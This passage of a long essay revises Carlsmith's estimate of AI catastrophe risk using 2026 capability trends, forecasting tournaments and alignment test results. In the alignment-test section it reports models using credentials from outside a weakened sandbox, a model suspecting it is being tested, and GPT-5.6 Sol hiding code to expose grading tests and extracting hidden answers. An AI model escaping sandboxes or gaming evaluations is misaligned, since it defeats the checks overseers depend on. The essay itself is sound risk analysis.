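Ajeya Cotra, whose brain-based model Carlsmith cited in 2021, now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Cotra then raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

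The working week METR reported in November is about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her February guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then. By the end of the year, someone who held her January forecast should therefore have shifted towards expecting faster progress, but someone who held her February forecast had no reason to.

Reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic varied in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a doubling was big news for him. Mowshowitz had already allowed for rapid acceleration, so he changed his views only slightly. He thinks anyone making a major update had previously made a mistake. That is too strict, because someone who had reasonably given a doubling a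 30% chance could still learn a lot when it happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was also slightly too cautious. The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the experts expected over eight months had appeared before the survey closed.

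The panel's longer-range views changed much less. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of participants moved by one level or less.

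Experts in the same wave estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that, in every professional occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, expected it in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 60% chance by 2065.

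That figure covers incentives as well as feasibility, so it is comparable to Carlsmith's first two premises combined, which he gave 52% by 2070. The panel's definition is in most ways harder to satisfy than his. The superforecasters' medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 40% by 2070. The people and definitions differ, but the 23-year gap suggests that forecasters now expect AGI considerably sooner.

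### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Some sceptics accept the benchmark results but doubt what they imply about real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

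Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Performance also varies by subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra had a record score in maths but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

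METR found a similar weakness in its new tests of judgement. It asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way.

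The trends are strong evidence that AI will do long, well-defined technical work better than people. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the APS definition in premise 1, because strategy, persuasion and original research all take judgement. But Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and even if performance on real work lags 40-fold behind the benchmarks, closing that gap would take only about five doublings, or three years at a doubling every seven months.

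### The most that the first two premises can add

Suppose these trends make a forecaster certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. If she uses Carlsmith's credences for the other premises, her total is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%. If she uses the superforecasters' credences instead, it is about 0.3%.

| Who | Premises 1 and 2 together | Product of the six scores | Product if both were certain |
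|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 59% | 30% | 51% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 52% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 44% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 24% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 72% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 15% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Estimates rise most, proportionally, for people who doubted that APS systems would arrive or that anyone would want them. Aschenbrenner's total rises fivefold. Wallace gave the first premise only 10%. He isn't in the table because he didn't score the last premise, but his other figures would imply a 21% chance that AI disempowers humanity.

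The superforecasters' total barely changes because they already expected capable AI. Carlsmith's product rises from 25 to 34 times theirs, so complete agreement about capabilities would widen the ratio between the two estimates. This fits the finding from the 2023 debate that many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes.

A realistic update leaves some doubt. Suppose a forecaster starts at 65% for premise 1 and thinks the trends of 2026 were four times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 13:7 to 52:7, which raises her probability to 88%. If she also assigns 95% to the incentives premise, her overall estimate would be 8.3%.

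If Carlsmith had been certain of both premises, his estimate would still have been just under 10%. He raised it to above 10% in May 2022, so he must have become more worried about the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

### What earlier arrival does to the later premises

A forecaster's probability for premise 3 is an average over the dates when APS systems might arrive. Suppose she gives it 55% if they arrive by 2035, because there would be little time to prepare, and 25% if they arrive later. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her probability for premise 3 is 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. If she then becomes sure they will arrive by 2035, it rises to 55%. If she treats the first two premises as certain and uses Carlsmith's figures for the others, her total is 13.6% instead of 9.9%.

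How much an earlier date matters depends on whether alignment research also speeds up. Suppose dangerous systems were 12 years away at the old pace and alignment needed ten more years of work. If capabilities advanced twice as fast, the systems would arrive in six years. Alignment research would take five years if AI also doubled its speed, but almost seven if AI made it only 1.5 times as fast.

METR's tests of judgement are a reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can often check quickly whether a change raised a benchmark score, while alignment researchers may have no quick way to check that a system would behave well once it was powerful enough to take over. But a lot of alignment research consists of ordinary programming and experiments, which AI already speeds up, and choosing good capabilities experiments takes judgement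 too. So it is hard to tell how much more capabilities research will gain.

Early arrival also leaves more years before the 2070 deadline for a catastrophe to happen. If APS systems carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk by 2070 would be about 5% if they arrived in 2060 and about 18% if they arrived in 2030. The extra years matter much less if most of the danger comes soon after arrival. With a risk of 2% in the first year that halves every year afterwards, the total is about 4% in both cases. Forecasters who expect a quick takeover should therefore focus mainly on preparation time, while those who expect decades of living beside unreliable systems should also consider the extra years before 2070.

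Faster progress also leaves less time for warning shots. Soares expected AI to jump over the narrow band of capability that could produce useful ones. If a system at the top of that band can handle tasks ten times as long as one at the bottom, AI would take almost two years to cross the band at the old doubling time of seven months, and about one year at 3.6 months. Nobody knows how wide the band is in these terms, and task length is a crude measure of the power to do harm. Still, a year-long crossing would be slower than the jump Soares expected and would give governments some time to react, though many laws take longer to pass.

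People also have to recognise a warning when it comes. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration in AI research, and its August 2026 risk report discussed that danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, a company that was looking for the signal failed to recognise it at first. More encouragingly, METR was able to check Anthropic's assessment from outside the company, and it has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.

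These effects partly offset each other. Less preparation and more years at risk raise the probabilities of the later premises, while small early failures could lower the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 if people respond to them. Among the superforecasters' estimates, the 5% for disempowerment has the most room to change, since raising it to 10% would double their overall estimate.

### What the alignment tests found

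Tests of how models behave give more direct evidence about premise 3 than any measure of capability. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and checks whether they use passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

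The large fall from 39% to about 3% shows that Anthropic can reduce a fault once it can measure it. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suspicion of being tested probably isn't the main reason for the fall. Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion than Mythos 5.2 and behaved almost as well, so most of the improvement came before the extra suspicion. This isn't certain, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

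The effect on premise 3 depends heavily on whether misaligned models can recognise tests. Suppose tests would show low rates of bad behaviour 80% of the time if safe systems aren't much harder to build, and 40% of the time if they are. Seeing low rates then gives a likelihood ratio of one-half for premise 3, which lowers Carlsmith's 40% to 25%. If misaligned models often recognise the test and behave well, tests might show low rates 70% of the time even when the premise is true. The ratio is then 0.875, and 40% falls only to 37%.

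OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced more worrying results. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the instructions and set-up can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate may partly reflect how it was tested.

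### Why people disagree about the likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks that cheating like Sol's is twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false, which is a modest likelihood ratio by most standards. Her odds on the premise go from 2:3 to 4:3, and her credence from 40% to 57%. With Carlsmith's other figures, this alone raises the total from 5.1% to 7.3%, a larger increase than certainty about incentives would produce. If she is also certain of the first two premises, the total reaches 14%.

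Another forecaster could read the same METR report and choose a ratio near 1. She thinks a model trained to pass automatic checks will learn to exploit bad ones whether or not alignment is hard in the long run, and that developers will fix the habit because customers hate it. The first forecaster sees a model pursuing its score instead of doing what its developers wanted, and she expects more dangerous failures to begin the same way. They agree on what Sol did but disagree about how common such cheating would be if alignment turns out to be manageable. Nobody can observe that case separately, so more reports of cheating may not resolve the disagreement.

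The wording of the premise adds to the confusion, because a model that openly cheats looks less attractive to deploy. A result showing open cheating can therefore be evidence both that safe systems are hard to build and that companies will notice the unsafe ones.

Conservation of expected evidence settles one part of the argument. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say, offhand, that he would accept evidence from experiments as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. That is inconsistent, because anyone who would raise an estimate after bad results has to lower it after good ones. If a forecaster at 40% would go to 57% after a rise in rates of bad behaviour, and thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely, she has to go down to 23% after a fall. If she is 80% sure that the rates will fall, she should still go down to about 36% when they do.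 She can dismiss Anthropic's improvement only if she thinks good test results are equally likely whether or not the premise is true, and in that case she can't learn much from bad results like Sol's cheating either.

Periods without a disaster are also evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and on the other it has none. Someone who sees three deliveries pass without a strike should lower her credence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly, if each new AI model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster on a pessimistic theory and none on an optimistic one, it would take about 34 harmless releases to halve the odds of the pessimistic theory.

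Some dangers may give even less warning. A driver's estimate of her crash risk stays low until a second before the crash, and an AI that waits for the right moment to act could similarly look safe for years. People who expect this kind of danger have good reason not to be reassured by a year without incidents, but they also can't claim that each new laboratory failure proves them right.

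## Who has forecast AI well, and which way the errors ran

Nobody can score a forecast about 2070 yet, but many of the people who gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe also answered questions that have since resolved. If one side had done much better on those questions, a reader would have some reason to trust its unresolved forecasts too.

### The persuasion tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had answers. Four of these concerned AI performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*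 gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. Someone who gave 9.7% to each of four things that then happened would have a Brier score of 0.82, and someone who gave 24.6% would have 0.57. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030.

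The experts were still less wrong than the superforecasters, and likelihood ratios measure how much credit they should get. All four results have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Treating them as a single result favours the experts by a factor of about 2.5, while treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a factor of about 65. The right number is probably closer to 2.5, so the experts deserve somewhat more weight on the speed of AI progress.

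Across all the resolved questions, though, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but in that field it made them more accurate. The climate results count against concluding from the AI results that forecasters generally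 underestimate new technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

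That advice is useful for Carlsmith's first premise, where there are trends to extrapolate, but much less useful for the fifth, because there are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from.

### Accuracy and beliefs about the risk

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

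Superforecasters did not have a better record overall than the AI experts in this tournament. That undermines a common argument for low estimates. Many people prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction to the experts' 3% on the grounds that superforecasters have better records. The experts did forecast AI test scores better, but that doesn't show that 3% is right. Assigning a 25% chance instead of 7% to a score that an AI system then achieved shows no particular skill at judging whether people could keep control of that system.

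Forecasting skill may still matter on long-range questions. The participants were mostly good forecasters with similar scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Similarly, height barely predicts which professional basketball players score the most points, but it matters a great deal for becoming one. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, which puts them at about the 3rd percentile. The result gives no reason to give their guesses about 2100 equal weight. The accuracy scores also combined subjects as different as AI, bioweapons and carbon capture, and someone can be good at forecasting one and poor at another.

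Other research gives little reason to expect superforecasters to beat specialists in every field. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviewed the published studies and found surprisingly few that compared the two groups. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also rejects the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure comes from comparing forecasts pooled by a sophisticated method with those from a thinly traded prediction market among the analysts. When both groups used markets, they did about equally well.

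*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, says that its respondents aren't known to be skilled forecasters. It also says they are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

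More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09. The 2030 results will at least show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the other forecasters in their views about extinction.

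AI forecasters may offer a quicker way to test whether forecasting skill transfers to unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander writes that they now match skilled people on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how their success declines on less traditional ones. An AI can answer thousands of questions of many kinds for little money, whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks to answer a few. But the test won't include a resolved question about permanent human disempowerment.

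### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The tournament participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at how later forecasts had fared over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most still underestimated the pace of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
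| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
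| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Problem | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and when they said something would happen in six months, a better forecast was six to 18 months.

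Todd's own FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were higher than most. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it got close more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also failed to appreciate that low test scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to see only a two-point gain and expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%.

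The mathematics result surprised almost everyone. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to score. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he didn't write those questions, though he is a member of the panel. But he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his conclusion supports that article. Most of the table is about tests and revenue, where AI companies have done best. He mentions that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. More questions about office work and fewer about mathematics might have made the forecasters look much more accurate.

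A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, avoids some of this problem because the organisers set all the questions before anyone knew the answers. The survey had 421 respondents, who answered at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
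|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

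These errors ran in both directions, and two of the forecasts were almost exactly right. The forecasters were far more worried about AI than most people. Half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, whose work Carlsmith had used, came third of the 421, so a worried person can evidently forecast benchmarks well.

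The survey doesn't show that worry makes forecasts more accurate, though. Respondents who expected these machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who did very slightly better but not by a statistically significant amount. One reason may be that people with similar expectations about benchmarks can still disagree about what the scores mean for ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, and Lifland, who expected it around 2031. They differ mainly over how good a guide benchmarks are.

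### Forecasts that came too early

Over a longer period, the best-known errors about AI ran the other way: forecasters expected human-level AI too soon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this last finding to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed with her. Her correction makes experts look better, but the predictions whose dates had passed were still wrong.

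The people who publish predictions may not be typical. When the researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but such a survey attracts less attention than a famous scientist promising thinking machines within a generation. AI Impacts thinks predictions are biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still considers AI predictions fairly informative.

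More recently, from about 2017 to 2022, people in the self-driving car industry talked very confidently about cars that would need no human driver. Some companies have since given up, including Cruise, which General Motors owned. Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the general idea was sound, but it took longer than predicted. Several attempts to automate factory work failed in the same period. Physical work in unpredictable places may be harder for AI than mathematics, or harder to turn into a product. Either way, a person who judged AI progress by self-driving cars in 2018 would have overestimated it.

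Company leaders have missed several dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September 2026, five had been resolved, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold had come true on time. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

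This looks much worse than Todd's conclusion that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but the site deliberately collects the loudest claims, and a bold prediction for 2025 can be marked wrong years before a cautious one for 2035 can be marked right. Some of the failed predictions may also come true after a short delay. By October 2026, for example, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though that isn't the same as 90% of all code.

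*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent scenario with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. They had expected AI companies to reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

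Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds more sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they take METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If so, the speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

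In under a year, the scenario went from well behind schedule to partly ahead of it. The November judgement relies on one estimate with a wide margin of error, and the most dramatic dates in the scenario haven't arrived. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described 2027 as their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so it would be unfair to count AGI arriving in 2029 as a simple failure. Their best-supported claim to skill is that they came closer on revenue and the general speed of progress than forecasters who thought the scenario absurd.

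Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress erred in both directions. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. So the tendency to underestimate AI is clearest for benchmark scores, especially since 2022, and hasn't been constant across AI forecasting.

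### Whether errors about capabilities carry over

The superforecasters' low total depends mostly on what they think will happen after AI becomes powerful. If they were wrong about mathematics tests, they may also be wrong about that.

Correcting the superforecasters' scores on Carlsmith's premises changes the risk estimate much more if the correction extends beyond premise 1. The experts gave the four AI test results average odds of about 1 to 3, roughly three times the superforecasters' odds. Suppose, as a rough correction, that a reader multiplies the superforecasters' odds on the premises by three. If she corrects only premise 1, their 80% becomes 92%, and the product of the six scores rises from 0.21% to 0.24%. If she also corrects premises 3, 4 and 5, those become 81%, 50% and 14%, and the product rises to 1.8%, almost nine times the original 0.21%.

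There is a decent argument for extending the correction. Premise 5 depends on what AI could do with hacking, persuasion and strategy, and a person who underestimated AI in mathematics may underestimate it in those areas too. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts also said in advance how much certain AI abilities would raise their estimates of epidemic risk. An expert who is surprised when those abilities arrive should raise her estimate immediately, even without a new theory of epidemics.

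A similar surprise occurred in the AI Digest survey. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and the company did. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

The same survey also provides evidence against a general correction. Its respondents were accurate on most benchmarks, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and far too high for public concern. Their errors about the effects of AI didn't follow from their errors about its abilities. Stronger AI could also help people control it by finding faults in software or doing alignment experiments. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%, though they could be wrong about that too.

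The survey's question on public concern was about the country's most important problem, and well under 1% named technology. Polls in 2026 found that most American adults wanted AI to slow down, but people can support a restriction without caring enough to vote on it. For premises 4 and 5, Carlsmith hoped that visible failures would provoke a strong response, so worried forecasters who overestimated public concern may have been too optimistic about this part of the argument. However, the figure is from 2025, before AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

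Superforecasters have largely stopped underestimating the speed of AI progress but remain more optimistic than experts about its effects, which also suggests that speed isn't the main source of disagreement. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Yet about 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that superforecasters had also been the earliest to expect AI to overtake them at forecasting, with a median date of 2028 compared with the experts' 2030.

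More direct evidence about harm might reduce disagreement. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged noticeably after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. Some of the convergence may have come from respondents moving towards the group's view. But the trial measured what people could do with AI's help, which is closer to the disputed question than a benchmark score is.

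There is no equivalent trial for forecasts about alignment and disempowerment. Kokotajlo's record on AI progress is among the better ones, which is a good reason to take his 77% for premise 1 seriously, but it gives much less support to his 95% for premise 5. A sceptic's good record on wars and elections gives equally little support to an estimate of 5% for premise 5.

### How people end up in each group

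Forecasting records are harder to interpret because worried experts and sceptical forecasters aren't random samples of people who have studied the question. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to work on it, which raises the average estimate among specialists and lowers it among people outside the field.

Suppose 1,000 thoughtful people look into AI risk. Half conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and half that it is 1%. Half of the first group then go to work on AI safety, but only a tenth of the second group do. The field now has 300 people, 83% of whom put the chance at 10%, compared with 36% of the 700 people outside it. The median estimate is 10% among specialists and 1% among everyone else, even though nobody exaggerated and the original group was evenly split.

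Selection also affects who becomes a superforecaster. On many of the questions that earn people the title, the safest answer is that nothing dramatic will happen. Answering them well takes skill, because most people expect dramatic events too often. But these questions may also favour people who are slow to believe in a break with the past, and we can't tell from their scores whether they would recognise one. Some forecasters with excellent records, including members of a team called Samotsvety, have given much higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than the tournament's superforecasters did.

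Money and status could bias both sides too. AI safety researchers may find it easier to raise funds if people think the danger is large, while AI companies can sell more if people think it is small. These accusations are easy to make but hard to test, so neither is a good reason to change an estimate much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveying the same people repeatedly, as the institute does with its expert panel, as more promising, because this could show which of them change their minds appropriately when new evidence arrives. A volunteer panel still has selection bias, but its members can't replace their old forecasts without anyone noticing.
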